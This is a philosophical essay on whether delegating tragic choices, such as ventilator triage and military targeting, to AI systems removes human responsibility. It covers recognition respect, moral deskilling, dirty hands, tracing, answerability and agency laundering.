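Whether the physician with one ventilator faces a real dilemma affects the case for taking the choice from her. If Tessman is right that she fails morally whichever patient she saves, then Munch and colleagues have a strong reason to relieve her, since making the choice guarantees that she does wrong. If critics of dilemmas are right and she does nothing wrong, Munch and colleagues' argument gives no reason to relieve her. Danaher's argument still gives one, because she may suffer whether or not she does wrong.

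### Published replies

Some philosophers reject both arguments' assumption that delegating to AI creates a responsibility gap. Ezio Di Nucci denies that people lose any responsibility by delegating, and Kiener (2025) argues that harm caused by AI typically leaves many people responsible rather than nobody. If either is right, there may be no gap for people to benefit from.

Others accept that gaps exist but want to close more of them than Danaher does. Crootof found Danaher's paper challenging but expected to keep arguing for closing accountability gaps, though with more nuance. Da Silva (2024), in *Responsibility Gaps*, calls Danaher's position rare and mentions a possibility between the usual views, that a gap can have something bad about it without being bad overall. How bad it is would then depend largely on its consequences, such as whether severely injured people go without compensation.

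Da Silva (2024) turns this into a test in a companion paper, *When to Fill Responsibility Gaps*. Under the proposed test, someone should fill a gap only if it involves more than trivial harm, it was unavoidable or worth permitting, and somebody can do something about the harm. Filling it must serve a purpose of holding people responsible, such as apology or compensation, and there must be no other way to achieve that purpose. There must also be a particular person whom others can reasonably call on to fill it. One of Da Silva's examples is a hospital that automatically follows an AI system's recommendation about which of two patients will go without care.

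The test's result is mixed in the ventilator case. A public fund could pay compensation, so no individual would need to be held responsible for that purpose. But a fund cannot give the 80-year-old's family a sincere apology or an honest account of what happened, so somebody would probably have to accept responsibility and provide them.

Lang and colleagues go further and argue that people should routinely volunteer to take responsibility. In their example, a radiologist suspects that a tumour is malignant but defers to an AI system with a better record, which rates it benign. The tumour is malignant, and the patient dies. Lang and colleagues do not think the radiologist deserves blame for the system's error, but they think everyone who knowingly built or adopted an opaque system should accept a share of the responsibility that would otherwise fall to no one. Clinicians and hospitals would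 explain the decision and answer for the harm, and developers would try to anticipate errors and prevent repeats. They think it would be wrong to refuse, even though nobody could fairly blame a person who did.

Their example involves a mistake, whereas in triage a patient will die even if the system works perfectly. The proposal can be extended to that case, but doing so would bring back some of the burden Danaher wants to remove. The physician would be spared choosing between her patients but would have to apologise to the 80-year-old's family for a choice she did not make.

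## The case that a person should bear the weight

Danaher counts the physician's relief as a benefit, but other writers think it is itself a loss. Some hold that a hospital owes its patients a decision made by a person who feels its weight. Others fear that people who stop making hard moral choices will lose the ability to make them, or that armies will kill more readily once killing troubles nobody. Each of these claims could be true without the others. A hospital could owe its patients a human decision even if its physicians never lost that ability, and soldiers could lose their moral judgment without wronging anybody they fought.

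### Recognition respect

In *Bearing the Moral Weight* (2026), the philosopher Christine Susienka argues that a person whom a judge sends to prison for life, or whose insurer refuses to pay for life-saving treatment, deserves a decision from someone who appreciates what it will mean for their particular life. She holds that something would be missing even if an AI system always reached the conclusion that human experts would have reached. She avoids calling this a responsibility gap, because that term usually concerns who answers for an error or a bad outcome.

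In her view, recognition respect is missing. The term comes from the philosopher Stephen Darwall, who distinguished it from appraisal respect in 1977. Appraisal respect is esteem for someone's character or achievements, and some people earn more of it than others. Recognition respect means giving proper weight to the fact that someone is a person when deciding how to treat them, and it is owed to everyone. A judge may have no esteem for a murderer and still owe him recognition respect.

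Susienka's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Doctors and judges have duties to particular people because of their roles.
2. When a doctor or judge makes a decision that will change such a person's life, respecting her takes more than reaching the right answer. Someone has to see her as a moral equal in a vulnerable position.
3. That requires a moral agent who understands the stakes, endorses the decision for this person and takes responsibility for it. Susienka calls this bearing the moral weight.
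4. An AI system cannot do this, because it has no self-consciousness or emotions and does not share human vulnerability.
5. So a doctor who only reports a system's output denies her patient recognition respect, even if the output is correct.

Susienka anticipates the objection that the fourth step rigs the argument. She replies that even if a machine could one day bear the weight, people would still have to ask whether to pass their duties to something that lacks their relationships with one another.

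She also complains that predictive systems judge people by their postcodes, their parents and the fate of others like them, and says that we can learn nothing about an individual case from probability. This goes too far, because survival figures are relevant to the choice between the two patients, and a physician deciding without a machine would rely on them too. The difference would have to be that the physician also understands what the figures mean for the patient.

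The ventilator case is urgent in a way that Susienka's own cases are not, but it has the feature she cares about most, since the physician already has duties to both patients. If the system only advises, the physician can still bear the weight, provided she makes up her own mind. If it decides alone, nobody considers what the decision means for the 80-year-old. A system that narrows the options to one name fails that patient just as badly, because the physician never thinks about her.

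However, the 80-year-old may be sedated and never learn who or what decided. If recognition respect is an attitude, she can be deprived of it without knowing, much as a man's friends can wrong him by mocking him behind his back. If it matters only when people experience it, only her family gains. A human decision may also include no recognition. During a bad week in a pandemic, a physician might choose between two charts in thirty seconds and go on to the next pair.

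### Whether patients would want a human decision

Patients may care more about surviving than about who decides. Suppose that physicians pick the likelier survivor in 80 of every 100 pairs of patients, while a system does so in all 100. With the survival chances from the lottery example, 60 per cent for the younger patient and 30 per cent for the older, the system would save 60 people and the physicians would save 54:

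$$80 \times 0.6 + 20 \times 0.3 = 54$$

The 100 pairs contain 200 patients, so someone equally likely to be any of them would have a 30 per cent chance of surviving if the system decided and a 27 per cent chance if physicians did. Many people would choose the extra three points over knowing that a human being had thought hard about them. But an 80-year-old who knows she is the older patient in her pair has reason to prefer the physicians, because she can be chosen only if they make a mistake. They choose the older patient 20 times in 100, and 6 of those 20 patients survive, whereas the system never chooses her. Whether patients prefer the more accurate decider may therefore depend on whether they are asked before or after they know which patient they are.

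Susienka accepts that some people would rather have a machine decide, for example if they belong to a group that courts have long treated unfairly, and she would not stop them. She also cites a 2021 poll in which more than half of Europeans supported replacing some legislators with AI, though she takes this as a reason to ask why people trust one another so little. If others owe a patient recognition respect, the patient can presumably waive it, as patients can waive confidentiality. Waiving it works less well when two patients need the same ventilator, since one might want the machine to decide and the other the physician. Susienka favours a right to a human decision in some cases, but would let the public debate which ones.

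### Suffering and acknowledgment

It is also unclear whether the physician's suffering helps anyone, since the 80-year-old dies either way. Susienka could answer that she asks for recognition, not suffering, although she does say that such decisions "ought not leave us cold." A physician can be moved by a patient's situation while making the decision and not suffer over it for years afterwards. If that is enough, a hospital could relieve much of her burden by having colleagues share the decision, or by giving her time off and counselling, and still leave the choice to people. But the physicians who take their patients most seriously may also be the ones who suffer most.

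Alternatively, the system could assign the ventilator and the physician could acknowledge the loss to the 80-year-old's family, along the lines that Lang and colleagues propose. People already answer for things they did not decide. As Filler points out in *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*, a US Navy captain answers for a collision that happened while she was asleep. For AI systems that influence decisions to go to war, *Institutionalizing proxy responsibility* proposes a formal arrangement in which someone takes responsibility for a decision that another person or a machine has made.

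This would give the family much of what Susienka wants. But suppose the daughter asks why the ventilator went to the other patient. The physician can repeat what the system reported, which Susienka thinks is inadequate, or she can go through the case herself and say she would have decided the same way. The second answer comes close to bearing the weight, but to give it honestly she has to work through the choice, and much of the burden returns. If she concludes that the system was wrong, she may be worse off than if she had made the decision herself, because she has to explain a death she would have tried to prevent.

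### Harm to the person who delegates

Susienka also claims that people who hand over such decisions degrade their own dignity as well as the patient's. She draws on the American philosopher John Dewey, who argued in 1937 that democracies begin to fail when citizens lose their sense of "effective responsibility," meaning that they no longer feel their contributions matter. She thinks a society that routinely let AI systems make these decisions would encourage the same detachment.

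Part of her argument concerns how rules change. A judge who has to impose a harsh sentence on the man in front of her may come to think the law is unjust. A physician who has to apply a protocol that counts age might start to doubt it when she meets the 80-year-old, and raise the matter with the hospital's ethics committee. The protocol could go unquestioned for years if a machine applied it. This is a good reason to keep people involved, but they need not make every choice. A committee that reviewed each death and met the families might raise the same doubts. And a physician who gives up one kind of decision to spend more time with her patients is not obviously treating herself as if she had nothing to contribute.

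### Moral deskilling

The philosopher Shannon Vallor (2013) makes a more testable claim in *The Future of Military Virtue*, warning that automated weapons could cause moral deskilling, the loss of the capacity for moral judgment through lack of practice.

Vallor's argument starts from Aristotle's view that people acquire virtues by habit. Someone becomes honest by repeatedly telling the truth, at first with guidance from honest people, and over time learns whom to tell, when and how. Aristotle called this judgment *phronesis*, or practical wisdom. Vallor adds that moral skill does not guarantee virtue, since a person may know what to do and fail to do it, but that virtue requires it. Soldiers who never practise moral judgment will therefore lack military virtues such as compassion and integrity, however good their intentions. She thinks the risk remains even when a person supervises the machine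 and can intervene.

More recent work extends the worry to systems that only advise. Ringquist and Thompson (2026), who teach at the US Army Command and General Staff College, point out in *Artificial Intelligence and Data Biases* that deferring is also a habit. A commander who accepts a sound recommendation every time, especially under time pressure, may become a worse judge even though each decision was good. They add that a commander who routinely ignores useful tools lacks prudence. Güneysu (2026), in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons and the Rise of Violence without Moral Restraints*, expects autonomous weapons to make military personnel slack off at first and eventually lose their professional ethics.

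The argument is plausible, but the direct evidence for it is thin. A good test would compare people's moral judgment before and after they had worked with such a system for some time, but neither Vallor nor Ringquist and Thompson offer one. Ringquist and Thompson say the Israeli army's use of AI in Gaza cut decisions from minutes or hours to seconds, but they explicitly leave aside whether the officers involved lost any moral skill. Susienka cites research in which people rely heavily on a system's recommendations even though they know its limits. Deskilling might begin that way, but someone can follow advice for years and still judge well without it.

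Vallor's precedents mostly involve other kinds of skill, such as those of machinists whose work lost value when factories bought automated tools. She acknowledges that computers also freed many office workers from filing and copying to do more demanding work, and that people in the 1920s worried needlessly that the telephone would ruin their capacity for moral interaction. She writes that whether a particular technology causes deskilling is an "empirical question."

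The prediction is also open to doubt. Rebera and Wood (2025) argue that the conduct of drone pilots in Ukraine shows that martial virtues still matter in modern war. If so, fighting at a distance through a machine does not by itself destroy them. But pilots still exercise judgment, so their conduct is weaker evidence about weapons that choose their own targets. A review of Vallor's later book, *Technology and the Virtues*, in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* notes that technology has always changed how people exercise virtues, from navigating a canoe by the stars to flying on a commercial airline. By the same reasoning, an officer who no longer picks targets might become better at deciding where to use a weapon and what limits to set on it.

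*A Taste of Armageddon* treats moral injury as a deterioration of character, which just institutions have a duty to prevent. On this view, a soldier could lose moral capacity by killing as well as by never having to decide whether to kill. Vallor's comparison with crafts may therefore make practice look safer than it is, since carpenters do not usually get worse at carpentry by practising it.

The main weakness of the deskilling argument in the ventilator case is that most physicians rarely or never make this choice. Whatever skill they bring to it must come from other decisions, such as when to stop treatment or which patient to see first. A system that took over only the rare tragic choices would therefore deprive them of little practice, but one that also took over everyday decisions might leave them unable to step in when it failed. Danaher limits his proposal to tragic choices, which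 partly answers Vallor if hospitals keep to that limit.

### Dirty hands

In war, another reason to want people to carry the burden is that their guilt might protect others. The political philosopher Michael Walzer described the classic case in 1973. Rebels have hidden bombs in apartment buildings around a city. A politician who believes torture is abominable nevertheless orders his men to torture a captured rebel leader to find out where the bombs are. Walzer thought the order could be justified and the politician would still have done wrong. Philosophers call this the problem of dirty hands. Walzer wanted leaders who would give the order and feel guilty about it, because their guilt would show that they still took the rule against torture seriously. Leaders who do should be less willing to break it for a worse reason.

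Filler applies this idea to military AI. He worries that confidence scores and approval procedures will let commanders experience violence as "technically authorized rather than personally owned," and he compares this to putting their decisions through a moral car wash.

Elke Schwarz, of Queen Mary University of London, thinks discussions of "responsible AI" focus too much on design and legal compliance. In her September 2026 essay, *The Ethics of Responsibility in a World of Military AI*, she traces the word "responsibility" to Latin terms for pledging something in return. She argues that being responsible therefore means answering to other people, and that anyone who uses force must regard everyone affected as human beings rather than datapoints. The idea does not depend on this etymology, which cannot settle what commanders owe. It resembles Susienka's view but also covers strangers and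 enemies, to whom a soldier has no duty like a doctor's. Schwarz had warned in *On the new demise of ethics* (2025) that the erosion of ethics in war might spread to the rest of public life.

Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, asked a United Nations audience which decisions in war we would still want people to make if we had all the technology we could imagine (Scharre, 2017). A story he told in a talk about his book, *Army of None* (2018), suggests one. He was with a sniper team on an Afghan mountain when a girl of five or six circled their position with a couple of goats, reporting on the team by radio. Taliban fighters arrived soon afterwards. When the team later discussed what they would do if it happened again, nobody suggested shooting her. A machine that simply followed the laws of war would have killed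 her, though Scharre believes that this would have been wrong, even if lawful because she was taking part in hostilities.

The story supports the need for human judgment more clearly than the need for a person to bear the weight. The Rangers could see that she was a small child who did not know any better, but an engineer might build a machine that also spared small children. The case for human burden depends on a further claim, that people hold back partly because they would have to live with what they did.

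In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Scharre recounts how a Soviet warning system reported in September 1983 that the United States had launched five nuclear missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, told his superiors that the system was malfunctioning. He doubted the warning because the system was new, an attack with only five missiles made little sense, and the ground radars showed nothing. But Scharre also stresses that Petrov understood how many people would die if he got it wrong. Unlike guilt, which can restrain only a person's later actions, this kind of dread can restrain him before he acts.

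People are already losing opportunities to feel that dread. Scharre said in 2018 that drones able to find and attack an enemy without asking permission did not yet exist. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) reports that ten autonomous drones killed at least two soldiers near Bakhmut in 2024, probably the first such deaths, and that autonomous weapons killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026. A Ukrainian drone maker described launching the drones knowing that everything in the selected area would die. Once someone had chosen the area, nobody had to choose a particular person to kill.

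### Whether guilt restrains anyone

Guilt is an unreliable restraint. Scharre grants that people make mistakes and commit war crimes, and soldiers sometimes kill out of fear or revenge. Guilt may also come too late to help the victims, as it did in the case of Claude Eatherly, a former American pilot. Renic and Schwarz recount in *Crimes of Dispassion* that Eatherly felt immense guilt over his fairly minor part in the bombing of Hiroshima. By 1959, when the philosopher Günther Anders began writing to him, he was a psychiatric patient. His case shows that even a small role in a large operation can weigh heavily on someone.

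Taking responsibility does not prevent errors either. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) describes commanding a Ranger platoon during a long firefight in Afghanistan in 2009. His snipers, his machine-gun team and intercepted radio messages all appeared to confirm an enemy position, and he authorised his men to fire. They hit the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos immediately told his commander that the decision and the responsibility were his. His conduct is a good example of what Schwarz and Filler want from a commander, but even a conscientious officer can be wrong when all his information agrees. Ramos now argues that machines should inform such decisions in close combat but not make them, and he thinks AI might have helped him by flagging contradictions.

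If a machine would do better, insisting on a human decision also harms people. Filler says that a commander who rejects a more precise AI system, and so causes avoidable harm, also has dirty hands. The Blog of the APA's *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022) goes further and argues that states would be obliged to use autonomous weapons that obeyed the laws of war as well as weapons under human control do on average. Fewer soldiers would then suffer psychological harm or become culpable for wrongs. This reverses the argument from guilt, since it treats the soldier's guilt as a harm to be prevented. The reversed argument would fail if soldiers' guilt prevents enough killing to outweigh the harm to them, but we cannot tell from anecdotes about individual officers whether it does.

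The restraint argument has little force at the bedside. When two patients need the only ventilator, one will die however guilty the physician feels. Guilt could save lives by leading a hospital to buy more machines, but only if the people who set the budget felt it, and they seldom have to choose between patients.

### If the machine decides exactly as a person would

In *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, Skerker, Purves and Jenkins observe that critics of autonomous weapons have struggled to explain why it matters whether a machine or a person kills a soldier. They also ask whether the critics' objections apply equally to long-distance weapons that people control. One way to isolate the difference between a machine and a person is to suppose that both would always make the same decisions.

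If machines and soldiers would attack the same targets in a given battle, guilt would not have prevented any particular death, and the argument that guilt restrains killing loses most of its force. It could still apply to the decision to fight, because a government that no longer had to ask its soldiers to kill might start more battles.

The deskilling argument still applies if the system might not always choose well. If it began to choose badly when a new disease appeared, physicians who had lost their judgment might not notice. Vallor also gives a reason to preserve moral skill that doesn't depend on machines failing. She thinks we would regret losing human craftsmanship even if machines could make all the same goods, and that moral skill is worth far more than craftsmanship. But this is a reason for people to exercise moral judgment somewhere in their lives, and they could do that without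 choosing who gets a ventilator.

Susienka designed her claim about the patient for this situation, so nothing here weakens it. Her opponents can no longer appeal to the lives that a more accurate machine would save, so they have to argue that the 80-year-old loses nothing when no person decides. Suppose the patient's daughter learns a year later that a machine made the choice, and that the physician would have made the same one. She shares Susienka's intuition if she feels that the hospital slighted her mother, but not if she cares only whether the choice was fair. In the example of 100 pairs, where the machine is more accurate, anyone who shares the intuition must weigh that slight against six lives. Susienka accepts that using AI may sometimes be the best option overall, but wants people to recognise what they give up.

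## The case that responsibility stays with those who delegate

Danaher recommends delegating some tragic choices because he thinks it makes people less responsible for them. Many philosophers doubt this. A hospital board has to buy a triage system, a company has to train it, and clinicians have to carry out its decisions. If these people remain responsible for a patient's death, delegation will bring much less relief than Danaher hopes. It may also give them an excuse to avoid questions the patient's family has a right to ask.

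### The hospital managers

Ezio Di Nucci, the author of *The Control Paradox* (2021), argues that people who delegate a decision keep all the responsibility they would have had for making it. Danaher illustrates the argument with a variation on one of Di Nucci's cases. A hospital's managers have to divide a budget between treatments for different illnesses. They let a machine do it, and something goes wrong. The argument runs roughly as follows:

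1. If the managers had divided the money themselves, they would have been responsible for the result.
2. They still decided how to settle the question, and they settled it by choosing the machine.
3. Other people may share the responsibility, such as a manufacturer whose software had a fault, but that does not reduce the managers' own.
4. So the managers are as responsible as they would have been without the machine.

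People's reasons for buying such systems support the second step. *Responsibility beyond Control* (van de Poel and Sand) notes that Di Nucci thinks people adopt autonomous technologies to gain control. A hospital board might install a triage system so that every ward follows the same policy day and night. It could then hardly claim that it had no control over the decisions.

Danaher accepts that people can hold the managers responsible for the decision to delegate. But he argues that the managers still lose some responsibility by delegating, and gives three reasons.

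He first argues that delegating a choice differs from making it. Raz's two farmers, for example, are not responsible for where the arbitrator draws their boundary.

But the arbitrator is a person. If she draws the boundary unfairly, the farmers can demand her reasons and blame her. They lose responsibility because she takes it on, which a triage system cannot do. The farmers also agreed to arbitration of their own dispute, whereas the board is delegating a decision about other people's lives. A closer comparison is a father who tosses a coin to decide which of his two sick children gets the last dose of medicine. People might think he did the right thing, but they would still expect him to explain it.

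Danaher also argues that anyone who appreciates how tragic such choices are should be slow to blame people for delegating them. This seems right, but it does not show that the managers are any less responsible. Others can hold them responsible, listen to their explanation and conclude that they did nothing wrong.

Danaher's last and most important reason concerns Di Nucci's assumption that the managers would have been responsible if they had decided for themselves. Danaher thinks it is often unfair to expect anyone to take responsibility for a tragic choice. If so, Di Nucci's comparison shows only that the managers should be equally free of responsibility whether they delegate the decision or make it themselves.

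This reply proves too much, because it would also excuse a physician who chose between her two patients at the bedside. The hospital could then protect her without a machine, by no longer punishing her. Danaher answers that people go on blaming those who make tragic choices, and that machines could be "the disruptive force we need" to break the habit. That is a prediction about how people will react, which philosophical argument cannot settle. The reply also doesn't cover ordinary mistakes. If the machine underfunds a cancer ward because someone typed in the wrong number of patients, the loss comes from an error rather than a tragic choice, and Di Nucci's argument applies in full.

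### Tracing responsibility to an earlier choice

A driver who is too drunk to brake in time has little control over his car when he hits someone. People blame him anyway, because while he was still sober he could have decided not to drive. Philosophers call this way of assigning blame tracing. *Artificial agents* (Veluwenkamp and Hindriks, 2024) uses drunkenness to explain how someone who lacked control when the harm occurred can be indirectly to blame if they had control earlier.

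An autonomous machine has no operator at the moment it acts, but Veluwenkamp and Hindriks point out that it has "enablers," such as designers, manufacturers and regulators, who were in control of their own choices when they made them. Johannes Himmelreich makes a similar argument about war. As Oimann and Tollon explain, he thinks that a commander who cannot control what an autonomous weapon does can still control the *risk* that it will do harm, and that this is enough to make her responsible.

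Tracing works for the drunk driver because everyone knows what alcohol does, but it works less well when nobody could have foreseen the harm. In *Mele's Digital Zygote*, Søgaard and Stamatiou (2025) imagine a spam filter that blocks an email containing a child's positive HIV test, so the child goes untreated and dies. Developers start a neural network with random parameters and adjust them using randomly chosen batches of data, so training can produce any of a vast number of different networks. The data the network processes after release may also differ from its training data. Søgaard and Stamatiou conclude that developers cannot tell in advance which of the network's errors are foreseeable.

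That makes it hard to blame developers for negligence, which means failing to prevent a *foreseeable* harm. If nobody can separate the foreseeable errors from the rest, developers seem to be responsible for all of them or for none. One argument for holding them responsible for all is that they profit from the network's successes and so should accept its failures. But then a careful developer would be as responsible as a careless one.

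This dilemma seems avoidable. Søgaard and Stamatiou call an event foreseeable if most people would have given it a high probability beforehand, and the probability depends on how one describes the event. Suppose that a triage system misjudges 2 patients in every 100, independently of one another. Nobody could have foreseen that it would misjudge this 80-year-old. But the chance of at least one misjudgment among the first 100 patients is about 87 per cent:

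$$1 - 0.98^{100} \approx 0.87$$

A drunk driver is responsible for hitting a pedestrian even though he could not foresee which one he would hit. Rao makes a similar argument about developers in *Why the Responsibility Gap is Not a Compelling Objection*, a student essay on autonomous weapons. Developers can be responsible for a weapon's failure without having predicted exactly how or why it would happen, if the failure was of a known kind and they had not done enough to rule it out. Tracing responsibility back to an earlier choice therefore still works for known kinds of error. It is weakest for new ones, for example if a triage system had learned to favour patients scanned on a particular machine and no reasonable test would have revealed it.

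Søgaard and Stamatiou deny that neural networks create a new responsibility gap, because they think human actions are unpredictable in the same way. They think the problem is with the ordinary idea of responsibility. Their view is hard to accept, since people distinguish careful drivers from careless ones without being able to predict individual accidents.

Foresight is much less of a problem when a triage system works as intended. The board knows that whenever two patients need one ventilator, one of them will probably die. Tracing then leads to the board, but it may not show that the board is to blame, because the board may have a justification. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks give the example of a woman who breaks a promise to help a friend move because her own mother needs urgent care. They think she does nothing wrong, since the more important duty overrides the promise. If the duty to the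 50-year-old overrides the duty to the 80-year-old in the same way, the board does nothing wrong either. Tessman would object that some duties cannot be overridden, so the disagreement about moral dilemmas also affects whether tracing can establish blame.

### Whether there is a gap to fill

*The risks of autonomous machines* (Hindriks and Veluwenkamp, 2023) argues that there are no responsibility gaps. On its account, some harms are accidents for which nobody deserves blame, and when blame is fitting, it falls indirectly on people such as engineers, manufacturers or regulators.

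They think the real danger is a *control gap*, a mismatch between what a machine can cause and the moral control it ought to have or imitate. A triage system can determine who lives, but it may be unable to recognise a moral reason that its designers overlooked. Those who build and use such systems have a duty to reduce the resulting risk to an acceptable level, for instance through safety engineering or meaningful human control. Focusing on what people should do before anyone dies seems more useful than looking for someone to blame afterwards, but it offers nothing to a family whose mother died even though the risk was acceptable.

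Daniel Tigard reaches a similar conclusion in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021). According to Danaher's summary, he argues that there is no gap if others can trace responsibility to a person. If they cannot, and the machine is not a fitting target for blame either, it is a mistake to demand that somebody be responsible, so there is still no gap. Tigard sees holding people responsible as a flexible set of practices that can adapt to new technology. In *Find the Gap* (2024), Shannon Vallor and Tillmann Vierkant agree that people routinely hold one another responsible despite gaps in knowledge and control, but object that Tigard does not clearly explain what justifies these practices. They argue that the practices are justified because they help make people more responsible.

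Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, accepts that gaps can occur but thinks pessimists exaggerate the problem. Søgaard and Stamatiou cite his condition that a gap arises only when a harm did not result from carelessness or malice, which excludes many of the cases that worry people most. According to Gogoshin (2024), in *A way forward for responsibility in the age of AI*, Königs also argues that sanctions aimed at preventing future harm could satisfy the public's desire for justice without retribution. Gogoshin goes further and argues that the practice of blaming people is so flawed that gaps in it threaten nothing worth protecting.

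These philosophers often argue from different ideas of what responsibility is. Oimann and Tollon found nobody who believes in responsibility gaps and also bases responsibility on our practices of holding people responsible. Writers who believe in gaps tend to start from the capacities a responsible person must have, such as control, while Tigard starts from the practices. He and Sparrow therefore disagree about what a gap would be as well as about whether one exists.

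The denials are most convincing when what is missing is someone to blame, and less convincing when it is an explanation. If an earthquake cuts the hospital's power and a patient dies, the family may look for somebody to blame, but they suffer no injustice if there is nobody. The 80-year-old's daughter, however, might accept that nobody did wrong and still think someone at the hospital should tell her why her mother did not get the ventilator.

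### Owing an answer without being at fault

Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility*, offers a theory that would support the daughter's demand. He defines responsibility as *answerability*, which means that others can reasonably ask a person to give her reasons for what she did. In his view, someone is answerable for a harm if two conditions hold:

1. She caused the harm or contributed to it.
2. She had a duty to guard against harm of that kind.

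Neither condition requires fault, so Kiener calls this strict answerability. Williams's lorry driver meets both conditions because he killed the child and, like everyone who drives, has a duty to guard against hitting people. The parents can ask him to explain what happened, to assure them that he took care and to acknowledge his part in the death. A short answer may be enough, but he owes it even if they already know that he was driving carefully, because they may need to hear it from him.

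Kiener's argument builds on the legal philosopher John Gardner's idea that a reason does not disappear when someone fails to act on it. If a parent has reason to take her children to the beach today but cannot, she then has reason to do the next best thing, such as taking them tomorrow or apologising. If the driver walked away, saying that the death was bad luck and nothing to do with him, he would show contempt for the child and the family, so Kiener argues that the next best thing is to answer them. Kiener presents the argument as the best explanation of what people expect of the driver, but does not claim that it is conclusive.

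The philosopher David Shoemaker disagrees because he thinks people are answerable only for what reflects their judgment. The driver had no reason to hit the child, and he was careful, so he has nothing to change about his driving. Kiener could reply that Shoemaker has described when people should justify or revise their decisions, and that the driver owes the parents something else.

Their disagreement matters less for triage than it might seem. If the board chose a rule that favours the likelier survivor, the 80-year-old's death reflects the board's judgment, so the board would be answerable on Shoemaker's view too. It would also owe a fuller answer than the driver, who can say he did his best and had bad luck. The board would have to defend a rule under which some patients were bound to lose out. An opaque system makes that defence harder, since the board may be able to explain only why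 it trusted the system.

Kiener's first condition is difficult to apply to the 80-year-old's death because Kiener explicitly sets aside omissions. She died of her illness, and the hospital withheld a treatment. However, hospitals ordinarily explain decisions not to treat, and it would be odd if a physician had to answer for giving a dose that killed a patient but not for withholding a ventilator.

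Kiener thinks the problem with AI is too much responsibility rather than too little. In one of his examples, Carol writes software that speeds a car up when the road looks clear, but it sometimes mistakes a brief gap in fog for a clear road. Dan, the owner, fits fuel-efficient tyres that grip badly on wet surfaces. One foggy day the car speeds up, skids and crashes, which neither the software nor the tyres would have caused alone. Kiener holds both people answerable for the whole crash. He borrows from Michael Zimmerman the point that one person's responsibility does not shrink because others are responsible too. This supports the third step of Di Nucci's argument. A person's contribution may affect how strong her duty to answer is, but not whether she has one.

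A triage system might involve a dozen board members and fifty engineers, as well as testers, regulators and ward staff. The family cannot question them all, but Kiener thinks it would be arbitrary and unjust to question only a few. In practice, the family would probably question the clinician because she is the person they meet. She could then become what researchers call a moral crumple zone, someone who takes the blame for a failure she had little power to prevent.

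Kiener suggests that somebody should step forward. He had already considered, in *Can we bridge AI's responsibility gap at will?*, whether people could take responsibility for harm caused by AI simply by declaring that they did. Critics object that nobody can create responsibility out of nothing. He now replies that the person who steps forward was answerable all along, and that by doing so she gives others permission to question her in particular. A hospital could arrange this in advance by naming a board member to meet every family.

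Goetze (2022) argues in *Mind the Gap* that people who design autonomous systems have an ethical duty to take responsibility for them, even though they are not blameworthy for the harm the systems may cause. He calls the connection behind this duty *moral entanglement*. Lang and colleagues ask for something similar from everyone who knowingly builds or adopts an opaque system, but Goetze's argument is specifically about computing professionals. It is attractive because developers usually work far from the patient and could otherwise treat a death as the hospital's responsibility alone. They may also be the only people able to find out why a system made a particular choice.

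However, a company can say it takes responsibility without changing what it does. It could send the family a sincere-sounding letter and sell the same system to ten more hospitals the following week. For the duty to mean much, it should also require the company to investigate the death and correct any defect it finds.

### Agency laundering

Some people delegate so that nobody will question them. *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies* (Rubel, Castro and Pham, 2021) describes a university department chair who wants to abolish a subject. She has the power to do it but fears her colleagues' anger, so she appoints a committee of people she knows will vote to abolish it. When others complain, she says it was the committee's decision.

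Rubel and colleagues call this *agency laundering*, by analogy with mixing illegal cash into the takings of an honest business. They give five conditions, which in simplified form are:

1. Someone is morally responsible for a matter.
2. She gives another person, process or machine a causal role in it.
3. She implies that this other party has qualities such as neutrality or reliability.
4. In doing so, she obscures the extent of her own causal role.
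5. As a result, she fails to give an adequate account of what she is responsible for.

The last condition is the most important. Another chair might also expect the committee to abolish the subject, but appoint it because she believes departments should govern themselves. She has to explain only why she set up the committee, and she does so honestly. The first chair prevents her colleagues from asking about her real reasons.

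Their main example is Facebook. In 2017 journalists at ProPublica found that its automated system let them target advertisements at more than 2,200 users who had identified themselves as haters of Jews. The software rated this audience as too small and suggested adding other categories, including people interested in the Second Amendment. Facebook approved the advertisement with minor changes. After ProPublica published its findings, Facebook explained that algorithms had generated the categories from users' own profiles. Sheryl Sandberg, its chief operating officer, said the company had "never intended or anticipated this functionality being used this way."

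Rubel and colleagues do not dispute that. They object that Facebook built a system that sold advertising with very little human checking, saved money by doing so, and then presented the algorithm as the thing to examine. They take Facebook's promise to fix the problem as confirmation that the company had control over it. The example is fairly persuasive, although people who think Facebook had no duty to check advertising categories would reject the first condition.

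People can use an algorithm without laundering their agency. In Wisconsin, a defendant named Loomis challenged his sentence because the judge had considered his COMPAS score. The state's Supreme Court upheld the sentence because the judge had independent reasons for it, but it prohibited courts from using the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. Rubel and colleagues think this kept responsibility with the judges. By the same standard, a physician who hears a system's advice and gives the family her own reasons does not launder her agency. A board that let the system decide alone could also be honest if it openly defended its choice of system.

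Appealing to a responsibility gap can itself be a way of laundering agency. One of Matthias's original examples of such a gap involved a toy that learns to move around a house and injures a child. Rubel and colleagues suggest that if the manufacturer said nobody could have anticipated the injury because its learning system was opaque, it would be using the supposed gap to hide its decision to sell a toy it had not tested enough.

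### When the choice really is tragic

Danaher replies that agency laundering is a problem only if someone ought to take responsibility. He thinks nobody should have to take responsibility for a truly tragic choice, so nothing of comparable value is lost when a machine makes it.

This reply is a defence against blame, but not against Rubel and colleagues' objection. They object to people avoiding giving an account of their reasons, and someone can owe an account of a choice she isn't to blame for. Suppose a board secretly prefers younger patients because they leave intensive care sooner and cost less. It buys a system it knows will favour them and tells families that the system treats every case impartially. The choice between a 50-year-old and an 80-year-old may still be tragic, but the board has deceived the families about how it was made.

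To guard against such abuse, Danaher wants open discussion before anyone delegates. If delegation still causes serious harm that nobody anticipated, he would have a social insurance fund compensate the victims, so that no individual has to pay.

He does not say who should certify that a choice is tragic. The hospital board knows the most about its own resources, but it also has the most to gain from that finding. If the board rejected a proposal to buy ten more ventilators last year, the physician's choice may be tragic even though the shortage behind it came from an ordinary budget decision. A certificate covering only her choice would hide the board's part in the death.

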